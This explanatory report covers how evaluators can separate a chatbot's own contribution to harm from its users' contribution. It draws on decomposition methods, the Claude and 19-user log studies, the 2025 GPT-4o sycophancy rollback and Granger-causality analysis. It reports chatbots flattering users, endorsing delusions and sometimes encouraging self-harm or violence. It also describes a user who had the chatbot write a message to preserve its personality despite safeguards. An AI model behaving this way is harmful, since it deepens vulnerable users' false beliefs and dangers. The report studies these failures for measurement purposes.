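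The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the developer had trained the new model to be very careful with validation-seeking users, which made it somewhat worse with other users, so that its harm rates were 0.5% on ordinary chats and 0.2% on validation-seeking ones. The shift towards validation-seeking users would then raise the old model's overall rate by 0.195 percentage points and lower the new model's by 0.015. Averaging these two effects would hide that they have opposite signs. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both, and for a chatbot the simplest way is to publish all four harm rates, one for each model on each type of chat.

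### Deciding what counts as a kind

A decomposition can also mislead if its categories are too broad. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) gives the condition for treating the part that the mix doesn't explain as an effect: within each category, unrecorded characteristics must be distributed the same way in both groups. Suppose a tenth of validation-seeking users are manic, and the old model's harm rate is 13% with them and 3% with the rest, for an average of 4%. If the manic share grows to three tenths, the average rises to 6%. An evaluator who recorded only the broad category would conclude that the unchanged model had become worse.

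Finer categories reduce this problem, but the evaluator has to define them by what was true before the model replied. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) give the example of support logs in which an annotator reads each finished conversation and labels some users "easily frustrated". If the old chatbot gave unhelpful answers, it caused some of that frustration, so the label partly describes the chatbot. A category such as "users who became delusional" would have the same fault. An evaluator could instead use the opening message or something known about the user beforehand.

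### Response curves

Even among users who all want validation, some hint and others insist. A response curve plots a model's harm rate against the strength of the user's steering. Here are two invented models replying to people who write about a van parked outside, as in the earlier example:

| What the user writes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the van | 1% | 1% |
| Adds that it feels deliberate | 1.5% | 4% |
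| States that someone is watching them | 2% | 12% |
| Repeats this after the model disagrees | 3% | 30% |

The models would look equally safe in a test where users only mention the van. They also look fairly similar when most users are calm. If 90% of users only mention the van and 7%, 2% and 1% fall into the rows below, the overall rates are about 1.1% for A and 1.7% for B. If the mix shifts to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the rates rise to about 1.6% and 7%, an increase of half a percentage point for A and more than five points for B. Joint parts come from this difference in how much the same change in users raises each model's rate. If a new model's curve lies above the old one's by the same number of points everywhere, the joint part is zero whatever the users do.

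Real models have profiles of both types. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated users and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in almost all situations and Grok 3, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 behaved badly in most, while the behavior of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the Gemini models depended much more on the user. To measure sensitivity to framing, Huang and colleagues used a score that is zero both for a model that always affirms the user and for one that never does, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model affirms the user.

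The horizontal axis is harder to define than the vertical one. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) used three levels of user certainty, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". On average, models agreed more when the user sounded more certain, but the effect varied a great deal. When the user phrased the view as a command with low certainty, Llama 4 Scout was about twice as likely to pick one of two answers when nudged towards it as when nudged away from it. At high certainty, it was nearly 70 times as likely. When the user put the same view as a question, certainty made almost no difference. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view when the user sounded certain.

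Pressure that seems stronger to a person may also have less effect on a model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. Simply stating a wrong answer in a single turn led to sycophantic answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for appealing to an authority and 40% for appealing to what other people think. An evaluator who had ranked authority as stronger pressure than a bare statement would have plotted a sycophancy rate that fell as the supposed pressure increased.

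The most extensive test of this is *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the researchers behind the YouTube bots. The study asked eight models 200 questions, then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three turns, using 13 kinds of framing. Models gave in to plain repetition in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Of the models' final concessions, 84% first appeared right after the first push, so at least in these short conversations, the curve seems to jump early rather than rise gradually.

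The type of question explained 3.5 times as much of the variation as the model did, and 54 times as much as the framing. Models gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3% of conversations, but on personal choices they endorsed the user's preference in 77%, ranging from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Settings can also change the curve. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed personal choices in 25% of conversations instead of 44%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 90%. It therefore makes sense to draw a separate curve for each type of question and each form of pressure, and to record the settings along with the model's name.

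### Choosing a baseline user

A chatbot has no equivalent of the YouTube bots' recommendation-only path, so an evaluator has to measure how much a user's steering contributed by comparing that user with another. The main candidates are a neutral user, who describes the situation without taking a view; a typical user, who writes what people in that situation usually write; and an opposed user, who takes the contrary view.

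The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model says the user is being watched in 40% of its replies to the message about the van. If it says this to 10% of neutral users, the message's wording added 30 points, and the harm looks mostly user-driven. If it says this to 35% of typical users who write in with such fears, this user's wording added only 5 points, and the harm looks mostly model-driven. For an opposed user, who writes that the van is surely nothing, the rate might be 2%. The 38-point gap would then show that the model largely follows what the user already believes.

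A neutral baseline suits measuring the effect of a hint or a plea, but real neutrality is hard to achieve. The neutral prompts in Huang and colleagues' experiment still contained the user's own account of the situation, and Llama 3.1 8B gave sycophantic replies to 67% of the open-ended requests for advice in that condition. A typical baseline shows whether one user received unusual treatment, but it requires logs, becomes outdated as users change, and can hide a fault that nearly everyone triggers.

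Bhalla and Gligorić chose the opposed baseline because they regard sycophancy as a causal claim that the model would have answered differently had the user taken the other side. Their method needs no correct answer, so it works for moral questions and matters of taste. But it combines two effects, so a model that agrees more when the user is confident can get the same score as one that agrees less when the user is doubtful. Only a neutral condition would distinguish them.

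### What each design holds fixed

In ordinary logs from before and after a release, the model and the users change together. These logs give two of the four rates in the table, the rate for the old model with its users and the rate for the new model with its users.

Replay estimates the other two rates in the table. The evaluator takes the part of a real conversation that precedes a reply, the prefix, and has a different model write that reply. Only the model changes, so running old conversations through the new model estimates the 0.69%. Running new conversations through the old model, if it is still available, estimates the 0.49%. Comparing the models on identical conversations also avoids the problem of unrecorded differences between users within a category.

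Replay can also hold the model fixed and change the users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own. Across 20 categories of bad behaviour, changing only the conversations shifted the estimated rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Because the new model wrote all the replies, this shift includes the joint part and so doesn't give the size of the user-mix part in the formula above.

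A grid of simulated users varies both the user and the chatbot. Language models play the users, and each simulated user talks to every chatbot in the test, as in Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment. This is the most direct way to draw response curves and to see whether one model's weakness appears only with certain users. However, averaging over the grid's cells gives every kind of user equal weight, so the average will differ from the harm rate in real use unless the evaluator reweights the cells by how common each kind of user is in real use.

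A message edit changes the least. The evaluator rewrites a single turn, keeps the model and everything before that turn the same, and regenerates the next reply. Comparing many sampled replies to each version of the message gives the effect of that turn in that conversation. Removing "it is starting to feel deliberate" from the message about the van makes the baseline a neutral user, while replacing it with "it is probably nothing" makes the baseline an opposed user.

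### When the model changes its users

This arithmetic assumes that the model could have changed while the users stayed the same. Economists make the same assumption when they use today's non-union wages to estimate what everyone would earn without unions. Fortin and colleagues explain that abolishing unions would probably change non-union wages too, so those wages are not a proper guide to a world without unions. They also caution that a decomposition quantifies contributions in an accounting sense and may reveal little about the mechanism.

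A chatbot model affects what users write and perhaps whether they come back. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured the change in what people write, using image generators. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts and randomly assigned each person to a version of OpenAI's DALL-E, without saying which. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from the DALL-E 3 users writing different prompts.

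The formula would attribute about half of the improvement to the model and half to the users, with any joint part counted under the users because the researchers measured the effect of the new prompts on the new model. But participants were randomly assigned to models, so on average the groups wrote different prompts because the models were different. The whole improvement was therefore an effect of the model, and about half of it came through changes in what people typed. The task didn't involve harm, and the participants had a cash incentive to improve. Still, they adapted within 25 minutes to a system that kept no memory of their earlier attempts, and people who talk to the same chatbot for months have far more opportunity to adapt.

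The mix of users can change as well. In the worked case, validation-seeking chats may have doubled because the new model was more flattering, so people who wanted praise returned more often and people who found it tiresome left. The 0.49% rate for the old model with the new users would then describe a situation that could not have arisen, and the release would have caused the entire 0.885-point rise. If those users had instead arrived because a rival service closed, 0.49% would be a realistic estimate of the old model's harm rate with them. The four rates are the same in both cases, so the decomposition cannot distinguish between them.

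A company could find out by giving a random half of its users the new model and leaving the rest with the old one. Suppose that after some months validation-seeking chats make up 10% of conversations in the group with the new model and 8% in the other. The old model's harm rate in its group would be 0.92 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.412%. This means 0.117 points of the total rise would have happened anyway, and the new model would have caused the remaining 0.768, including any part it caused by changing its users. The method is imperfect because people in the two groups may talk to each other and some will have accounts in both.

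Users can also influence the model. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have linked sycophancy to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement favourably. If a developer trains its next model on ratings from a growing number of users who want validation, part of what the formula attributes to the model will come from those users. Randomly assigning the finished model would not reveal this, because the users influenced it during training.

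## What conversation logs show, and what confounds them

Investigations of harm from a chatbot usually start with its logs, the stored records of what users wrote and what the model replied. Logs come from real users with real problems, in far greater numbers than any laboratory study could recruit, so they are the best evidence of how often harmful conversations occur. They are much weaker evidence of why. In two studies from early 2026, Sharma and colleagues took a very large random sample of ordinary use, while Moore and colleagues collected logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them.

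### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as conversations about debugging code, which left 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: reality distortion (false beliefs), value judgement distortion (moral verdicts that users leave to the assistant), and action distortion (personal decisions that users leave to the assistant). It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence, and treating the assistant as an authority.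 Finally, it summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without seeing private text.

The scales measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe levels on the other two scales were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. One group of about 50 such cases included people who had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of their new beliefs, and most of them expressed no regret. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

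To find out how reality distortion arose, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 code summaries of 132 groups of conversations, 7,200 in all, with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Validation was more common than invention. The second most common mechanism was false precision, where the assistant gave confident details about things it could not know, such as what another person was thinking. Users mostly sought confirmation and then built on it, and few tested the claims against reality. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

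The researchers described user behaviour only in conversations they had already classed as distorted, which leaves out everyone who sought confirmation and didn't get it. Their data therefore can't establish that users drove these conversations, because they don't measure how often the model provides confirmation when users seek it. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 distorted conversations involved a user seeking confirmation. If 3,000 users sought confirmation that week, the model gave it to 30% of them, which would be a serious fault. If 90,000 did, the model gave it to 1%.

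### Labels that depend on the user

The rating scales make attribution even harder because several of their levels, including the severe level for value judgement distortion described earlier, depend on what the user does. One example in the instructions for that level is a user who asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person, with no mention of how the assistant answered. Another rule allows a mild rating when a user keeps asking for verdicts on minor matters, "even if the AI responds appropriately". A model that handled every such request well could therefore still score above zero if users kept asking.

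Reality distortion depends more on the assistant, but the rating instructions describe severe cases as ones where the user rarely or never pushes back. If two users received the same false confirmation, the conversation of the one who argued could get a lower rating. That makes sense for the study's aim of estimating the risk to users, since someone who rejects a false claim is in less danger than someone who believes it. But because the label combines the behaviour of both parties, it can't show how much each contributed.

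The same overlap affects the finding that distortion was more common when users treated the assistant as an authority. The instructions list "I trust your judgment more than mine" as a sign of severe value judgement distortion and "you know better than me" as a sign of treating the assistant as an authority. A single remark by the user could therefore raise both scores and make them correlate, whatever the assistant replied. To separate the user's contribution from the assistant's, an evaluator should score their messages on separate scales.

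The screening step also removed attempts to break the assistant's safeguards, requests for dangerous material and hateful content. Sharma and colleagues did this because they think an assistant should not empower malicious users. These conversations still count towards the 1.5 million, but none could receive a distortion rating. The published rates therefore leave out any distortion in conversations with people who set out to extract harmful replies, the group for which a user-driven explanation is most plausible.

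### A rise that coincided with new models

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to study trends, so Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which the user had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over this period but stayed below 10%. The sharpest increase came around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

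The new models may have been worse, but the researchers considered several other explanations. The six riskiest topics became more common, but distortion also increased within them, so the shift in topics can't account for the whole rise. The users may also have changed. By November, about 4% of the rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability, the largest increase among the four circumstances. Users might have been struggling more, though the researchers doubt that the population would change so steadily. Users might instead have become more willing to confide in Claude, or vulnerable people might have become more likely to rate its replies.

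The rise also took several months, whereas a worse model would be worse from its first day. This is only weak evidence that the release wasn't the sole cause, since a new model can gradually change its users, as described earlier. The researchers mention such feedback loops and decline to attribute the rise to any single cause. Their monthly figures support this caution, because the share of positive ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Either users had become more satisfied, or there had been a change in who gave ratings or why.

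On all three scales, users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. The thumbs-up rate was above average even where users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's guidance and regretted it.

These ratings can't establish whether people like being agreed with, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress might approve of any warm answer, and someone who has come to believe a false claim has no reason to complain about it. The researchers also treat each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking the assistant for something else. Topic is a less likely explanation, because the pattern was similar in every domain.

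If users reward distortion, training on their ratings could make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this using a preference model, which predicts how highly people will rate a reply and which developers use to score replies during training. They took 360 invented conversations designed to elicit distortion, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of replies that supported distortion, so selection neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may be why it did not favour distortion as users appear to.

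### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They found participants through a survey, press coverage and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The team defined 28 kinds of behaviour and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check each message for them. For each behaviour, the table gives the average share of a participant's messages that showed it, and the average share of the chatbot's messages to them that did.

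| Behaviour | User's messages | Chatbot's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 29.4% |
| Brings in metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest in the other | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Expresses non-romantic attachment to the other | 21.6% | 10.8% |

The chatbot also praised or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%.

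Per message, the chatbot endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. Message length confounds this comparison, because a chatbot's messages are usually longer than a user's and so have more room for a delusional claim. The rates also don't show whether the user or the chatbot introduced the delusion. In one log, the user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. In another, the user cited articles and the views of acquaintances as evidence against a theory about AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something.

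Averages over participants and totals over messages can also differ considerably. Two people supplied 48% of all the messages. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, which is about 23% of its output if it wrote half of the messages. The average in the table is only 9.1% because it counts each participant equally, and a large share of the romantic messages came from a few very long logs.

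The most serious failures involved few people. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56% of these and encouraged or assisted it after 10%. They also confirmed 82 messages about harming others. The chatbot encouraged violence after either 17% or 33% of these (the paper gives both figures). Only two participants sent more than four of these messages each, so the rate may mostly reflect how the chatbot behaved with those two.

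Because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had already come to harm, their data can't show how common such harm is or what distinguishes those who suffer it. They also excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so delusions appear in every log because of how they chose the sample. To find out whether frequent praise contributed, they would need logs from similar people who talked to the same chatbot just as much without coming to harm. If the chatbot had praised those people in 65% of its messages too, praise alone could not explain the difference in outcome.

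This kind of recruitment also misses people who don't think anything went wrong. Most of the Claude users who had apparently adopted a false belief still held it, and people like them would have no reason to join a support group or answer a survey about harm. The 19 logs therefore probably overrepresent people who came to doubt their beliefs or whose relatives intervened. The logs are also of little use for comparing models, because OpenAI's GPT-4o was the model in 81% of the messages where the researchers could identify one.

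### The main confounds

Models with different personalities attract different people, which Sharma and colleagues give as one reason not to apply their rates to other assistants. Users' choices can also make an old model look as if it is getting worse. Many participants in the 19-person study feared losing "their" chatbot, and people this attached may stay with an old model when others leave. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 100,000 users are strongly attached to it. If a new model comes out and all of them stay while 90% of the other users switch, their share of the old model's users rises from 1% to about 9%. The old model's logs will then contain a much higher proportion of intense conversations, although the model hasn't changed.

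Another confound is who gives feedback or donates logs. Sharma and colleagues point out that better models may receive fewer complaints about basic failures, leaving distorted conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about broken code, and 30 of the other 600 are distorted, for a rate of 3%. If the next model writes better code and receives only 200 such complaints, the same 30 distorted conversations are now out of 800, so the rate rises by a quarter, to 3.75%, only because the code improved.

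Topics also change with the time of year, so even a random sample depends on when it was taken. The main Claude sample comes from one week in mid-December, when many students have exams and many people are preparing to see their families. If a sample from the following July contained fewer distorted conversations, the cause could be a better model or fewer conversations about family arguments over Christmas. Comparing rates within topics, as in the decomposition method described earlier, helps only if the topic categories are fine enough to capture these seasonal differences.

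A log may omit some of the text that shaped a reply, as with the stored note in the van example. One participant in the 19-person study had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. The researchers could read the message because the user had pasted it. If the same text had been in the chatbot's stored memory or custom instructions, an evaluator would have mistaken the results for the model's normal behaviour. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not trace what users had said in earlier ones. System prompts cause the same difficulty when a company changes them without telling users.

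Even a complete log contains user messages that earlier replies have influenced. Moore and colleagues estimated that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages as it was across all the logs. This doesn't show that the chatbot was following the user, because it might have started the flirtation earlier. The figure would also be high if romance were concentrated in certain conversations, whoever began it. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but this may be because romance keeps people talking or because people who talk for hours are more likely to become romantic. Mehta and colleagues fitted a model of mutual influence to the same 19 people's logs to address this problem.

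Finally, the classifiers make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with a human labeller on 350 ratings from 50 conversations. The two gave the same level in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%. But the researchers had deliberately included many conversations that seemed severe, so these figures don't show how often the classifier raises a false alarm in ordinary use. If it wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,233 screened conversations as having severe reality distortion, it would raise about 550 false alarms, nearly half of the 1,140 severe cases it found. The screening model also misses cases. In a separate test, it discarded 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three distortion scales.

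Errors distort attribution more when they affect one party more than the other. In the 19-person study, users and chatbots appeared about equally likely to suggest that the chatbot was sentient. Human raters who checked a small sample agreed with Gemini on 13 of the 14 chatbot messages it had flagged for this, but on only 7 of the 12 user messages. If those proportions held for all the logs, the users' rate would fall from 20.6% to about 12%, while the chatbot's would fall only from 21.2% to about 20%. The samples are too small for a reliable correction, but they suggest that the apparent equality is an artefact. The figure for grand significance is even less certain, since a majority of the human raters agreed with Gemini on only 4 of the 13 messages it had flagged.

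### When a company changes the model overnight

An evaluator can avoid several of these problems when a company suddenly changes a model and its users stay the same. OpenAI created these conditions by accident in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

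ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and their lives and personalities can't have changed much over one weekend. They also didn't choose the new model, which replaced the old one without an advance announcement. The reversal strengthens the comparison. Suppose the share of replies endorsing a reckless plan had risen from 2% to 6% when the update arrived and returned to 2% when OpenAI withdrew it. A change in users could explain this only if they had become more reckless on Friday and returned to normal by Tuesday.

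The restoration also reached users at different times. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users got it later that day, so the two groups had different models for some hours. Comparing their harm rates directly would mix the model's effect with differences between paying and free users. It would be better to compare how much each group's rate changed. If the rate fell among free users first, and among paying users only after they got the old version too, the model would be the most likely cause.

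Several things would complicate such a study. The update was in place mainly over a weekend, so the right comparison is with other weekends. Once complaints spread, some users probably sent messages to see how far the flattery would go. The change to the system prompt came less than a day before the rollback began, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Conversations that began under the flattering model still had its replies in their context after the old model returned. The update also combined several changes, including new uses of memory and of user feedback, so the study could show that the update as a whole caused the problem but not which part did.

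OpenAI had an even better comparison available before the release, an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. But it looked at ratings, preferences and usage, and by those measures people liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. If it had also scored the replies in both groups for sycophancy, it could have measured the model's effect on real users. It relied on users' approval, which was higher for distorted conversations in the Claude data. OpenAI's account also says that the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the flattery.

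Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the rate of sycophantic replies before, during and after the update. The dates and the company's description are strong evidence that the model caused the change, but they don't show how large the change was or which users it affected most.

### Pairing logs with a randomised trial

Sharma and colleagues recommend following their log analysis with randomised trials. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined log analysis with a randomised trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people. In the logs, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

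In the trial, researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In ordinary logs, a difference between voice and text could come from the users, because people who want emotional conversations may also prefer to speak aloud. Random assignment removes that explanation. It also let the researchers vary the topic, which users normally choose, separately from the voice, which is part of the product.

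*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, compared with open-ended ones. Voice initially seemed to reduce both compared with text, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily. These outcomes concern how people felt, so the trial can't show whether any particular reply was harmful or what produced it.

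The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, whatever the voice or topic. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, beyond asking for a few minutes a day, so the trial, like ordinary logs, can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use the chatbot more. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by limiting some participants to ten minutes a day.

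## Measuring mutual influence across a long conversation

When a user's false belief grows over weeks of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may only be echoing a delusion that would have grown anyway. People have long worked radio and television into their delusions, and those technologies did not necessarily cause them. Alternatively, the user and the chatbot may reinforce each other. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot confirms it, and the user becomes more certain and says more, which gives the chatbot more to confirm. Psychiatrists call a similar process between two people *folie à deux*.

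Both explanations predict logs full of encouraging replies, so counting those replies doesn't distinguish between them. Mehta and colleagues instead examined the order of events in the logs of the 19 people who reported harm. If the chatbot only echoes the user, its delusional messages shouldn't help predict what the user will write next once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account.

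### Granger causality

This test uses an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the first one's past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second one's own past allows. The researchers first use the user's earlier messages to predict whether the user's next message will endorse a delusion. If adding the chatbot's earlier messages improves the prediction, the chatbot's delusional messages Granger-cause the user's.

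Despite its name, the test can't prove that one thing causes another. A falling barometer improves a forecast of rain, even for someone who knows how much it has rained lately, but it doesn't cause the rain. Mehta and colleagues therefore treat predictive dependence as necessary for influence but not sufficient. They used the test because an experiment would have meant deliberately drawing people into long delusional episodes, which would be unethical.

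### Four pathways of influence

A language model labelled each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. A message counted only if it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes and fiction did not count. The model flagged 27,677 user messages and 59,822 chatbot messages.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which influence flows along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages. The model works in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For a user's message, the equation is:

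log-odds of endorsing a delusion = user's baseline + β₁ × (accumulated influence of the chatbot's messages) + β₂ × (accumulated influence of the user's own messages)

The equation for a chatbot's message has the same form. Each β is a coefficient that sets the strength of a pathway. The accumulated influence rises with every delusional message and then fades:

influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence at this speaker's previous message + delusional messages since then)

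A larger λ means faster fading. Time is counted in turns of the party being influenced, and all influence returns to zero when a new conversation starts. The average estimates were:

| Pathway | Coefficient β | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
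| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

To test the echo explanation, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model. The fit became significantly worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2988.49 on 3 degrees of freedom (the pathway's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate). If the chatbot's messages carried no extra information, this statistic would typically be around 3 and would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand times.

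The statistic is this large partly because there is so much data. Across about 181,000 user messages, the full model multiplied the probability of each message's actual label by only about 1.008 on average. The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict the user's, but they add little to most individual predictions.

### Why the chatbot's influence lasts longer

The coefficients of 5.68 and 1.25 make the user look more than four times as influential as the chatbot. But the formula shrinks the influence once before it first acts, and the user's influence shrinks faster. The decay rates are 1.51 for user to chatbot and 0.86 for chatbot to user, so the effect of one delusional message after n turns is 5.68 × e^(−1.51n) in the first case and 1.25 × e^(−0.86n) in the second:

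| Turns later | User's effect on chatbot | Chatbot's effect on user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The two effects are equal when n = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3, so the user's effect is still slightly larger at the second turn and smaller from the third turn on.

With average baselines and no earlier influence, a delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the same chance for the user's next message from about 5% to 8%. The chatbot's effect eventually overtakes the user's, but by then both are tiny. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from the user raises the log-odds of delusional messages from the chatbot by about 1.6, and one from the chatbot raises the log-odds for the user by about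 0.9.

Yet the chatbot's average influence on the user was higher than the user's on the chatbot (0.38 against 0.24), mainly because the chatbot endorsed delusions more than twice as often, so its smaller effects accumulated. The confidence intervals for these averages overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

The chatbot's influence on itself was much larger. It averaged 1.09 log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of a delusional message, and in about a quarter of the chatbot's messages it raised the odds more than sevenfold. This is plausibly because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp increases in delusional content and the chatbot then sustains it. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

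The self-influence can include effects of the user's earlier messages, so it shouldn't be read as the chatbot's separate share of the blame. Suppose the user says the van belongs to the security services, the chatbot agrees, and its next five replies build on that agreement. The model attributes most of the later replies to the chatbot's own history, although they might not have occurred without the user's claim, or if the chatbot had disagreed at the start. The joint part of a harm rate presents the same difficulty.

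Anything that stays constant through a conversation can also be mistaken for self-influence. One participant kept pasting in a personality message. If that message made delusional replies more likely from start to finish, the resulting series of delusional replies would appear in the model as the chatbot's influence on itself.

### What else could produce the pattern

An outside event can affect both parties. Suppose the user in the van exchange has hardly slept for three nights. Their next message is jumpy but makes no delusional claim, so the labeller doesn't flag it. The chatbot responds to the tone by confirming the surveillance, and the user then asserts it too, as they would have done whatever the chatbot wrote. Because the chatbot's claim is labelled first, it appears to have prompted the user's. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated two series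 that had no effect on each other but shared an unobserved cause, and standard Granger tests reported a link between them. Repeating the analysis with time reversed guards against some other false results, but it did not rule out the hidden cause.

The subject of the conversation can have the same effect, because the model has a baseline for each participant but not for each conversation. Suppose half of a user's conversations are about recipes and contain no delusions. In the other half, about a cosmic theory, each message from either party has a 60% chance of endorsing a delusion, whatever came before. When the user's last message was ordinary, their next one will be delusional 60% of the time after a delusional chatbot message but only about 8% of the time after an ordinary one. This is because delusional chatbot messages occur only in conversations about the theory, while most of the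 ordinary ones in this comparison come from conversations about recipes. Accounting for more of the user's earlier messages would reduce the problem, but in the fitted model their effect fades within a few turns.

*Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that finding the same pattern in many settings can't distinguish a direct link from an equally stable confounder, so collecting more logs of the same kind would not help. Researchers have to intervene on the link itself, for example by replacing one of the chatbot's messages.

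Labelling errors are a more specific threat. Compared with the majority view of three human raters, the labeller was right about 67% of the user messages it flagged and found 80% of those it should have flagged. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75% and 82%. In *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007) found that when one series drives another, only measurement errors in the driving series can create a false influence in the reverse direction. In their simulations, such errors completely reversed the apparent direction of influence.

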